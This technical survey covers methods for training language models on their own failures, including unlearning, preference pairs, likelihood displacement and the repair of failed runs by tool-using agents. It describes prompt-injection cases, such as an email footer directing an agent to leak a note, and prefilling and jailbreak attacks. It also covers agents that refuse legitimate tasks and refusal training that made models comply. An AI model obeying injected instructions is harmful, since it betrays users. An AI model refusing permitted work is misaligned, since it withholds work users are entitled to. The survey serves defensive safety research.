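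More recent methods choose the tokens differently. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) multiplies each token's loss by an importance weight. The weights can either select a few tokens or spread the penalty smoothly, and they work with both gradient ascent and NPO. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses the forget and retain losses to learn which tokens to penalise, so it needs no outside model to label words. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), which uses rewards, reports that scoring each token works significantly better than giving the whole sequence one score.

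This approach suits private facts because they often sit in a few words, but harmful advice usually doesn't. A recipe for a poison may consist entirely of common words that are harmful only in combination. Preserving the general words could even backfire, since a harmful answer often opens with a phrase such as "Sure, here are the steps", and training the model to keep that phrase after a dangerous request would encourage it to comply. For failed safety answers, the developer would need to mark the harmful passage, which is harder than judging the whole answer.

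### Where the removed probability goes

Any penalty that lowers the probability of one answer raises the total probability of the others. Suppose a model has four possible answers to a dangerous request: harmful answer A (probability 0.50), a harmful paraphrase B (0.30), a refusal (0.15), and safe help (0.05). The developer has caught only A.

A gradient ascent step with a learning rate of one subtracts $1-\pi_A$, or 0.50, from the logit of A. It raises the logit of every other answer by that answer's current probability: 0.30 for B, 0.15 for the refusal and 0.05 for safe help. Converting the new logits back into probabilities gives the second row of the table, and repeating the procedure gives the later rows.

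| Steps penalising A | A | B | Refusal | Safe help | Total harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

The first step removes more than a third of A's probability but reduces the total chance of harm only from 0.80 to 0.76, because most of what A lost went to B. By the fourth step A has almost vanished, and the model is more dangerous than when training began. B started as the most likely alternative, so it received the biggest push at every step, and its growing lead eventually reduced the refusal's probability too. Ren and Sutherland described this effect. NPO would barely help here, because with $\beta=0.1$ its weight would still be around 0.9 after three steps.

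The example also shows why a developer should keep sampling. If the model generates new answers before every step, B soon appears and is penalised too. When the update penalises A and B in proportion to how often they occur, one step lowers the total harm to 0.77, and further small steps lower it more. But the refusal gains about six times as much probability as safe help because it was more likely to begin with. A model that already tends to refuse will therefore refuse more, even though the training gives it no refusals to imitate.

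Real answers overlap more than these four do. A and B would share many words and much of their meaning, so penalising A might also make B less likely, which would offset some of the shift towards B.

### The model's own answers as anchors

One way to influence where the probability goes is to raise some alternatives while lowering the failure. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, do this with answers that the model writes itself. They distrust the "preferred" answers in human preference data, many of which turned out to be harmful too, and want people to label only the bad ones. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), compares each bad answer $y_l$ with a group of $K$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_K$ sampled from the model:

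$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{D2O}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\rho(y_i)-\alpha\log\rho(y_l)\right)\right].$$

The first term raises the probability of the sampled answers, which keeps the model close to text it can already write. The second lowers the probability of the bad answer, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. In the experiments, $K$ was 11 and the original model served as the reference. Averaging over the group limits the damage that one harmful sample can do.

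The anchors have to be safer than the model's usual answers. In the example above, four out of five samples would be harmful, and raising their probability would make the model more likely to give harmful answers. Duan and colleagues therefore sampled the anchors with added instructions to behave morally. They trained Alpaca-7B, an early open model, on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and scored its answers with separate reward models for harmfulness and helpfulness. The last column below shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

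| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| Penalty without anchors | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| D2O without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |
| DPO with the same anchors | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

Without the anchors, D2O's loss has the same form as NPO's, so the third row reports a rare test of that kind of penalty on safety data. The penalty made the model less harmful but gave the lowest helpfulness score in the table. Adding the anchors improved both harmlessness and helpfulness.

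People labelled only failures, as the paper's title suggests, but the loss also trained the model towards safer answers that it had written under moral instructions. Most of the benefit disappeared when Duan and colleagues left out those instructions, which implies that these answers, the anchors, served as good examples. A model that could not write safer answers on request would have gained little.

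D2O was less harmful than DPO trained on the same answers, but only DPO kept almost all of the original helpfulness. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this loss as an unsolved problem with the method. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, was 38.6 before training and 38.7 after. In a further test on another model, they used GPT-4o to select better anchors, and helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78 while harmfulness barely changed. Good examples seem to matter most for teaching the model what to do instead of the harmful behaviour.

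Gradient ascent barely changed the model's harmfulness, helpfulness or MMLU score in Duan and colleagues' experiment, which is odd given that harmful answers nearly disappeared in Yao and colleagues' results. Duan and colleagues attribute their result to catastrophic unlearning, but it looks more like a run that stopped too early than a collapse. This makes gradient ascent a weak baseline for judging D2O.

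### Negative-only reinforcement in mathematics and logic

Reinforcement learning offers a purer test, because the model generates its own failures throughout training and the loss can ignore all other outputs. The best-known experiments are in mathematics. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems, sampling eight solutions to each and updating the model only on the wrong ones, with no KL penalty.

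The model's accuracy on new problems from the same collection rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, compared with 76.6% for PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from both right and wrong solutions. The researchers also gave each model 256 attempts per problem and measured the share of problems it solved at least once. Training on wrong solutions preserved the variety of the model's solutions and left this share unchanged at 96.9%. The share fell to 91.2% when the model trained only on right solutions, which narrowed that variety.

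Although this training is close to gradient ascent, it is stable largely because the data are on-policy. As a wrong solution becomes rare, the model seldom samples it and the penalty seldom applies, which has a similar effect to NPO's fading weight. Performance still declined noticeably when training ran for hundreds of steps. Adding the right solutions back with a tenth of the weight avoided the decline and matched PPO's accuracy.

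Later work found that the result depends on the model. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* had used only models from the Qwen family, and *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* repeated the comparison on three models with different training histories. Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved again, though less than when trained on both correct and incorrect solutions. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters, because the penalty kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, got worse.

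Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mirage or Method?* that the task matters as much as the model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on wrong answers, on right answers and on both. Qwen already knew mathematics well, and training on wrong answers alone raised its accuracy on one mathematics test from 40.8% to 68.7%, compared with 71.0% for both. On SynLogic, a set of unfamiliar logic puzzles, training on wrong answers alone left Qwen's accuracy at 1.5%, while right answers alone raised it to 24.8% and both together to 42.6%. Llama showed the same pattern on the puzzles.

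The four-answer example suggests why. Removing a wrong answer helps only if a right answer is likely enough to receive much of the freed probability. If the model almost never solves a puzzle, the probability mostly moves to other wrong answers. Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation better than their division of tasks into familiar and unfamiliar ones. They class mathematics as unfamiliar to Llama, but the model already solved about a third of the problems, so right answers were likely enough to gain probability. Training on wrong answers alone raised its score from 32.5% to 36.9%, most of the gain from training on both right and wrong answers.

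All three studies tested mathematics and logic, and none measured harmful answers or refusals. There is some reason to expect the favourable case to carry over to safety, because a safety-tuned model already answers most risky prompts well, and where it fails, a safe answer is often the most likely alternative. The prompts on which the model nearly always fails resemble the logic puzzles, and a penalty alone would probably do little good there.

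The two settings also differ in how they score gibberish. A mathematical verifier marks it as wrong, so a model that begins to collapse continues to be penalised. In safety training, the penalty stops once the model produces only gibberish, because a harm judge counts that as safe, and nothing in the loss then trains the model to recover. Developers could reduce this difference by counting useless answers as failures, as Yin and colleagues do for agents, but the judge must then recognise useful answers as well as harmful ones.

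## Preference pairs built from failures

A penalty only lowers the probability of a failed answer, so developers use preference pairs to also train the model toward a replacement. Each pair contains the failed answer as the dispreferred response and a better answer to the same prompt as the preferred one. Developers usually train on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

In the four-answer example, the first penalty step lowered the logit of harmful answer A by 0.5 and cut the total chance of harm from 0.80 to 0.76. If a pair also raises the logit of safe help by 0.5, the chance of harm falls to 0.72 and safe help becomes twice as likely. The probability of the harmful paraphrase B still rises from 0.30 to 0.36, but the penalty alone raised it to 0.43.

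### Where the preferred answer comes from

The easiest source of safe answers is the model itself. If it fails on a prompt in 20 of 64 rollouts, the other 44 are safe answers in its own words. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) selects answers that are safe, helpful and natural for the model, which disfavors curt refusals. It drops any prompt that has no safe sampled answer.

A developer can recover some of those prompts by adding an instruction that makes the model answer safely, then leaving the instruction out of the training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, used this method to get refusals from a small chat model and compared them with human-written refusals. The model assigned the human-written refusals a low probability, and training towards them made it refuse too often and lose earlier abilities. Training towards its own refusals had neither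 side effect.

A stronger model can answer prompts that the target model always fails, but its answers may be poor training data for safety. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only the source of the preference pairs. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 jailbreak prompts for three of the models.

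| Source of the pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 16% | 3% | 29% |
| Human-labelled pairs from the original dataset | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| GPT-4o's answer preferred to the model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| A larger open model's answer preferred to the model's own | 50% | 62% | 68% |

With GPT-4o's answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could tell preferred from dispreferred responses almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial differences between the two sources of responses instead of what makes an answer safe, but the researchers could not identify those differences. In a similar dataset, controlling for length, formatting or relevance had little effect or made the result worse.

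This evidence applies only partly to failure pairs. Wang and colleagues paired a stronger model's answer with the target model's, but did not require the target's answer to be harmful. In many pairs, the only consistent difference may have been which model wrote each answer. If every dispreferred response is a real failure, the answers also differ consistently in safety, although style may still be easier to learn. The human-labelled pairs suggest that much of the problem comes from pairing answers from dissimilar models. Both answers in those pairs came from models other than the target, but from models in a single family, and the results were much better than with GPT-4o.

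Editing the failure keeps most of the original style. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-turbo improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers with as few changes as possible. They aimed for better answers in general, not safer ones, and measured accuracy on a set of hard questions. Averaged over 18 checkpoints, DPO on the edited pairs lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, while DPO on pairs with entirely new GPT-4-turbo answers lowered it by 6.9. Training on the edited pairs with an objective that explicitly raises the probability of the preferred response increased accuracy by 2.9 points. On a second version of the test, the three changes were +2.8, −4.4 and +4.4 points, respectively. Edits led to higher accuracy than new answers on both versions, but DPO on the edits improved on the original model on only one.

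Edits are also useful when an answer goes wrong late. If both responses begin with the same text, the log-probability of that text cancels in the DPO loss, so the training signal comes only from the first change onwards. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) gives a DPO loss that starts at the point of failure, but leaves a comparison with imitating the edit to future work.

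Developers who reuse existing preference data need to check that the preferred answer is the safe one, since a reader may have preferred a harmful answer because it was helpful. *BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO, a method that swaps the two responses when the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe.

### Why the preferred answer can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. With $\beta=0.1$, if the preferred response's log-probability rises by 5 and the dispreferred one's falls by 5, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31. The loss drops by the same amount if the preferred response's log-probability falls by 20 and the dispreferred one's falls by 30. In the second case, both responses have become very unlikely, and the probability they lost has moved to answers outside the pair. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin,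 Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability during preference training.

This could not happen in the four-answer example, because each answer had its own logit. A real model computes the logits for the next token from a shared internal vector, so training that changes the vector to favour one token also changes the logits of the others. Razin and colleagues show that, for one-token answers, an update to this vector changes the log-probability of any other token $z$ in proportion to

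$$\langle W_z,\;W_{+}-W_{-}\rangle,$$

plus a constant that is the same for every token. $W_z$ is the set of weights that converts the vector into the logit for $z$, and $W_+$ and $W_-$ are the weights for the preferred and dispreferred tokens.

For example, suppose that the vector is a single number and the weights are +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". A developer trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The difference in weights is $-1-(-2)=+1$, so training increases the number. If it rises by 1, the logits change by +1, −1 and −2. If the probabilities were 80% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 10% for "Yes", they become 51%, 2% and 47%. Training has made "No" 22 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times, as intended, but it has also made "Yes" much more likely.

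Razin and colleagues found the same effect in real models trained on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. Early in training, much of the lost probability went to "Yes". By the 25th step, most of it had moved to "no" with a space in front, so in this case the reversal from "No" to "Yes" was temporary.

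### Refusal training that made models comply

Razin and colleagues then tested ordinary safety training on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models that already refused most unsafe requests. They took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and sampled two answers to each from the model they were about to train. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and when both answers were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them. The researchers then trained each model with DPO for one pass through 85% of the prompts.

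The only aim of the training was to make the models refuse, but they refused less often afterward. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs contained no failure. In one pair, Llama declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, and the dispreferred answer was also a refusal, with the same closing offer of other help. After training, Llama wrote the email. As with "No" and "Never", the two answers have so much in common that the update can make refusals in general less likely.

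To find such pairs, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the internal vector from which the model predicts its next token. If $S_+$ and $S_-$ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and dispreferred responses,

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle S_+,S_-\rangle-\lVert S_+\rVert^2.$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. On general preference data, the score correctly ranked groups of pairs by how much they would reduce the probability of the preferred responses. Edit distance, which counts changes to the text, did not, so a pair with very different wording can still cause displacement.

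### Whether real failure pairs avoid the problem

Pairing a refusal with a harmful answer should make displacement less dangerous, even if it doesn't prevent it. In the one-number example, training the model to prefer "No" to "Yes" pushes the number down. If it falls by 2, "No" drops from 80% to 52% and "Yes" almost disappears. The lost probability goes to "Never", which means the same thing as "No" and rises to 48%.

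Razin and colleagues' attempts to fix their training fit this account. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses.

| Training | Gemma | Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled refusals and non-refusals | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
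| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the likelihood term |

The likelihood term directly rewards the model for giving the preferred response. The last row uses a length-adjusted CHES score because longer dispreferred responses tend to raise the unadjusted score. The filter mostly removed pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals, which tended to score higher than mixed pairs. The preferred refusals still became much less likely after filtering, but the models refused more often, presumably because the lost probability went to other refusals.

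None of these runs isolates the effect of training on failure pairs. The human-labelled answers came from other models, and the run that used them had a fifth of the learning rate. The filter kept only about 18 pairs, which it selected for low similarity, not for containing a failure. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Still, a failure-only method would have excluded the two-refusal pairs. When Razin and colleagues trained on those pairs alone, refusal rates dropped as they had on the full set.

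Even with clearly contrasting pairs, DPO can protect a model less than training it to imitate refusals. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) paired refusals with clearly harmful answers and added retain data. They tested prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. DPO cut the success rate of these attacks on Llama-3-8B from 54.7% to 21.0%, while imitating the refusals cut it to 7.1%. After a harmful opening, the DPO-trained model gave the safe text a lower probability than the original model did.

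Zhao and colleagues blame the way DPO weights each pair. The weight is

$$\frac{\rho(y_l)^\beta}{\rho(y_w)^\beta+\rho(y_l)^\beta},$$

which shrinks as the gap widens, whichever response moved. With their $\beta$ of 0.5, a gap of 10 in log-probability reduces the weight to 0.7%, even if the preferred response has gained nothing. Their method, DOOR, replaces the DPO loss with two separate terms: imitation of the refusal, including after a harmful opening, and an NPO penalty on the harmful answer. It reduced the success of prefilling attacks to 5.5%. On attacks that append a computer-generated suffix to the prompt, however, DPO (13.3%) did slightly better than imitation (14.3%), and DOOR reached 9.3%. DPO's weakness was therefore greatest once a harmful answer had already begun.

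### Newer remedies

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes likelihood displacement as a critical issue and connects it with pairs whose two responses the model represents similarly. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that one DPO step also raises the probability of paraphrases of the preferred response, and suggests this as a possible cause of the displacement. In safety training, it would be welcome if other safe answers also became more likely.

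Several methods directly counter drops in the preferred response's probability. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Polish model trained with DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds shortcomings in both DPO-Positive and an ordinary likelihood term, and proposes a loss that guarantees a lower bound on the preferred response's probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes how DPO measures distance from the reference model.

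These remedies mainly address preferred answers that become too unlikely. A model can also learn to rank a pair correctly without changing what it writes, because the preferred answer can become far more likely relative to the other and still be too rare for the model to produce. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, found that DPO on pairs of the model's own answers reached almost perfect training accuracy but did not change how the model behaved when it answered freely, even on the training prompts. The report attributes this to a strong initial tendency to comply and a small dataset.

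### Giving more weight to hard failures

When a prompt has several failed answers, the developer also has to choose which one to pair with the preferred answer. *HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes Hard Preference Sampling, which favours rejected answers that a reward model scores almost as highly as the preferred one. The idea is that learning to reject these answers will also teach the model to reject worse ones.

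The method samples rejected answer $y_i$ with probability

$$q(y_i)=\frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward score and $\gamma$ controls the preference for hard answers. With three rejected answers scoring 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 and $\gamma=5$, the method picks the hardest 80% of the time and the easiest 2%. At $\gamma=-5$, it picks the easiest 86% of the time. Zou and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from −5 to 5 during training, so the model learned from easy failures first.

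They generated 100 answers per prompt for PKU-SafeRLHF and for HH-RLHF, a dataset on helpfulness and safety, and fine-tuned Llama3-8B. The reward margin is the change in the preferred response's log-probability minus the change in the dispreferred response's. On HH-RLHF, it rose from 0.35 with ordinary DPO to 2.72. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it rose only from −5.44 to −5.36. A separate reward model rated the quality of the answers no better on either dataset.

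The results were more favourable in direct comparisons on HH-RLHF, where a large language model preferred the new method's answers in 59% of cases and ordinary DPO's in 14%, with the rest tied. Twenty people rated answers to 30 questions, giving the new method an average of 3.93 out of 5 and DPO 3.82. Because the new method samples one rejected answer at a time, training took 64 hours, compared with 63 for DPO and 168 for a method that used the whole ranking.

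Zou and colleagues take the larger margin as evidence of fewer harmful answers, but a margin can grow while the preferred answer becomes less likely. They measured neither attack success nor refusal rates, so the case for using hard failures in safety training is still weak.

"Hard" also needs a narrower definition here. Zou and colleagues define it by reward, but an answer with nearly the same reward as a refusal could easily be another refusal. Pairing the two would recreate the data that made Razin and colleagues' models comply. A safer version would first restrict the rejected answers to those that a judge labels harmful, then favour the more convincing ones. Looking for the worst possible failures is probably unnecessary, because *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that making the rejected response worse adds little once the two responses differ enough.

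### Setting up a training run

Researchers disagree about how different the two answers in a pair should be. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some methods maximise the difference in quality while others make the smallest possible change. For safety, the evidence favours a large difference in what the answers do and a small one in how they are written. Pairing a harmful answer with the model's own safe answer to the same prompt meets both conditions well. Developers should leave out pairs in which both answers are safe or both are harmful. They can then find remaining pairs whose answers are too similar by using the CHES score, which takes one pass through the data to compute.

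If the model has no safe answer of its own, a light edit of the failure is probably better than a new answer from a stronger model. But the edit has to make the answer safe. Removing one dangerous quantity from a set of instructions may leave a preferred answer almost as harmful as the original.

A likelihood term is worth adding when the two responses are similar, as edited pairs often are, or when the model must recover after starting a harmful answer. It is less clearly useful when the responses differ, since filtering raised refusal rates more than the term did in Razin and colleagues' experiment. The term also makes the quality of the preferred answers more important, because the model will learn to give curt refusals if that is all they contain. The best weight for the term varies by model. Razin and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and chose 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma.

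During training, the developer should record the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses separately, because a fall in both doesn't show up in the loss, the margin or the training accuracy. A loss that drops almost to zero in the first few steps suggests that the model has found a stylistic shortcut. A fall in the preferred response's probability is a reason to sample new answers to both training and held-out prompts, and to count how many are harmful, how many are refusals and how many are safe and helpful. Training can continue if other safe answers are replacing the preferred one, but if harmful answers are becoming more common, the developer should stop and look for pairs whose two responses are too similar.

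## Repairing the failed trajectories of tool-using agents

A preference pair compares two answers to one prompt, but an agent produces many outputs in a single run and sees new information after each tool call. A failed run therefore often has only one or two bad steps among many good ones. Some methods correct those steps directly. Others have the model rewrite the whole run, then train it on the improved version.

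### One bad step in a long run

Training an agent to imitate a failed run would teach it the unsafe step. But the log-probability of a run is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, so penalising the whole run would make every action less likely, including harmless ones such as searching a mailbox.

Pairing a failed run with a safe one helps most when the two are identical up to the bad step, because the shared steps then cancel in the DPO loss. But separately sampled runs usually diverge early, so the loss also depends on differences unrelated to safety.

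*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that does household tasks in a simulator. In one task, the agent had to put a peach from the fridge on a dirty plate, and the safety rules required it to wipe the plate first and close the fridge afterwards. When the agent broke a rule, GPT-4o identified the responsible step and wrote short feedback. The researchers reset the simulator to that step and had the agent read the feedback and try again. They deleted the feedback and paired the unsafe action with the safe one. The training tasks produced 475 pairs, and the table shows the results on 32 other tasks.

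| Training | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1 |
| Imitation of safe actions | 19 | 7 |
| DPO on whole runs | 21 | 0 |
| DPO on whole runs that both complete the task | 19 | 0 |
| DPO on single steps | 19 | 9 |

Training on comparisons of whole runs didn't make the agent safer. In the peach task, the agent put the peach on the dirty plate and stopped. Training on pairs of single steps worked best, but imitation alone achieved most of the gain, and the two methods differed by only two tasks. On 138 variants with unfamiliar target objects, the share of tasks completed safely rose from 4.8% to 43.4% with imitation and 46.9% with step pairs. Finding the right step therefore seems to matter more than adding the unsafe action as a contrast.

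This approach needs a rule that detects each hazard and an environment that developers can restore exactly. Outside a simulator, developers can't always restore the environment, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

### AgentDojo and AgentHarm

Most research on repairing tool-using agents relies on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentHarm. AgentDojo tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. It has 97 user tasks covering banking, travel, office work and Slack (*Learning to Inject*, 2026), and 629 security test cases (*CommandSans*, 2025). Programs check separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. AgentHarm covers requests that are harmful from the start. It pairs harmful tasks with benign ones that differ only in intent, so it can also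 detect needless refusals (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, 2026).

A low attack success rate on AgentDojo can mean just that the agent is incompetent. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), no attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, but the model completed only two of 40 harmless tasks. In one of its failures, it wrote a plan instead of a tool call in the required format. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, attacks on the same model succeeded 76.8% of the time. Results from different papers are therefore not comparable, and an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the task completion rate.

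### How FATE works

Yin and colleagues' method, FATE (short for "failure-trajectory evolution"), has the model repair its own failed runs. It works as follows:

1. Run the current model on a set of development tasks. Some are ordinary, some contain an injected instruction, and some are harmful requests.
2. Score each run from 0 to 1 on security, task utility, avoidance of needless refusal, and validity of tool use. Keep the runs that fall short on any of the four.
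3. Show the same model the task, its failed run and the verifier's feedback, and ask for eight corrected runs.
4. Reset the environment, carry out each repair and score it in the same way.
5. Drop repairs that score below a minimum on utility, refusal or validity.
6. Drop any repair that another one beats, meaning that the other is at least as good on all four scores and better on at least one. The repairs that remain form the Pareto front.
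7. Choose among these with a weighted score, and fine-tune the model on the chosen repairs.
8. Sample eight more repairs for each failure and use reinforcement learning to favour those with a higher weighted score than the rest of their group.
9. Start again with the updated model. The main experiments use two rounds.

The weighted score is

$$r=\sum_{m}w_m z_m-\lambda\max_m\,w_m(1-z_m),$$

where $z_m$ is the score on objective $m$, $w_m$ is its weight, and $\lambda$ sets an extra penalty for the largest weighted shortfall. For legitimate tasks under attack, the weights are 0.35 for security, 0.30 for utility, 0.15 for refusal and 0.20 for validity.

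In one example from Yin and colleagues, a user asks the agent to find a travel coordinator's latest email and add the flight's arrival time to a project note. The email's footer contains an instruction to send the note to an outside address. The agent prepares an email to that address and never updates the note. It scores 0 on security, 0.25 on utility, 1 on refusal and 0.40 on validity, because the outgoing email is also an unauthorised action.

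The table shows five possible repairs with invented scores. The minimums for this kind of task are 0.6 for utility and 0.7 for both refusal and validity.

| Repair | Security | Utility | Refusal | Validity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the whole task | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | Below two minimums |
| Updates the note and sends it to the attacker | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Below one minimum |
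| Updates the note after a faulty tool call | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Chosen |
| Adds the time in the wrong place | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | On the front, lower weighted score |
| Adds the time in the wrong place after a faulty tool call | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Beaten by the third repair |

With $\lambda=1$, the third repair has a weighted score of 0.92 and the fourth 0.82. In the reinforcement learning stage, which has no minimums, refusing the task would earn 0.25 and leaking the note 0.18. The reward therefore discourages refusing a legitimate task almost as strongly as obeying the attacker.

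The filter does not require a minimum security score. Here the validity check catches the leak, but a subtler injection might tell the agent to paste a link into the note it is already editing, and the other three scores could stay the same. If all eight repairs included the link, one of them could become a training target.

FATE also differs from Lee and colleagues' method in what the model sees during training. The prompt for each chosen repair still includes the failed run and the verifier's feedback, neither of which a deployed agent would have. The model therefore practises correcting mistakes that have been pointed out to it, but the test results suggest that some of what it learns carries over to avoiding them in the first place. The model also writes a complete new run instead of fixing only the bad steps, and none of the four scores measures how much of the original it kept.

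### A signal that works in both directions

FATE also repairs runs that were too cautious. In another of Yin and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to summarize calendar invitations and mark a reminder as reviewed. The reminder mentions account security, and the agent refuses the whole task. The run scores 0.95 on security but 0.10 on utility and 0 on refusal, so it goes into the failure set. The chosen repair completes the task without exposing the unrelated security details.

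Repairs like this partly serve the same purpose as retain data, although they cover only harmless tasks that the model got wrong. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) offer some support for combining examples of useful work with refusals in *Beyond Task Completion*. Their agent operates a computer through its screen, and they trained it on ordinary tasks, refusals, and runs in which an agent avoids a hazard and then finishes the task. The refusals produced most of the resistance to attacks, while the runs that continued safely preserved more of the agent's ability to complete tasks.

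### What FATE achieved

The table compares FATE with other methods for Qwen3-8B on the held-out tasks. Reflexion gives the agent written notes on its past failures. Tool Filter and PI Detector are defences against prompt injection that run alongside the agent, so they have no AgentHarm results.

| Method | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: task success under attack | AgentHarm: harmful compliance | AgentHarm: valid refusals |
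|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% | 15.6% |
| Reflexion | 67.4% | 23.6% | 28.1% | 71.9% |
| Tool Filter | 55.2% | 31.2% | – | – |
| PI Detector | 60.4% | 34.8% | – | – |
| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% | 81.2% |

Harmful compliance fell sharply, and the model completed about three times as many legitimate tasks under attack, but more than half of the injections still succeeded. Yin and colleagues describe a 33.5% reduction in attack success compared with strong baselines, but that figure is the relative drop from the untrained model. Compared with Tool Filter, the reduction is only 1.2 percentage points. The better argument for FATE is that its task completion rate was eight points higher than Tool Filter's.

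On harmless tasks, FATE raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 74.2% to 83.6% and lowered its rate of broad refusals from 10.4% to 8.2%. It also improved all five model families and all six sizes of Qwen3 that Yin and colleagues tried. After training, injections still succeeded 71.8% of the time against the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), compared with 38.4% against the largest (32 billion).

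Yin and colleagues also used the trained Qwen3-8B as a judge on ATBench, the collection of safe and unsafe agent runs. It classified 77.8% of the runs correctly, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.4. However, they give no score for Qwen3-8B before training, so it is unclear how much of this result came from FATE.

### Which parts of FATE matter

The next table compares full FATE with other ways of training Qwen3-8B, including versions that leave out one component.

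| Training | Attack success | Task success under attack | Harmful compliance | Valid refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% | 15.6% |
| Imitating the failed runs | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% | 12.5% |
| Longer ordinary training | 78.1% | 15.4% | 67.2% | 21.9% |
| Randomly chosen repairs | 64.2% | 25.8% | 32.8% | 57.8% |
| No re-scoring of repairs | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
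| Repairs by a stronger model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% | 73.4% |
| No Pareto front | 58.6% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 71.9% |
| No over-refusal objective | 55.8% | 30.2% | 15.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning | 57.2% | 36.1% | 17.2% | 75.0% |
| Safety-only reward | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% | 70.3% |
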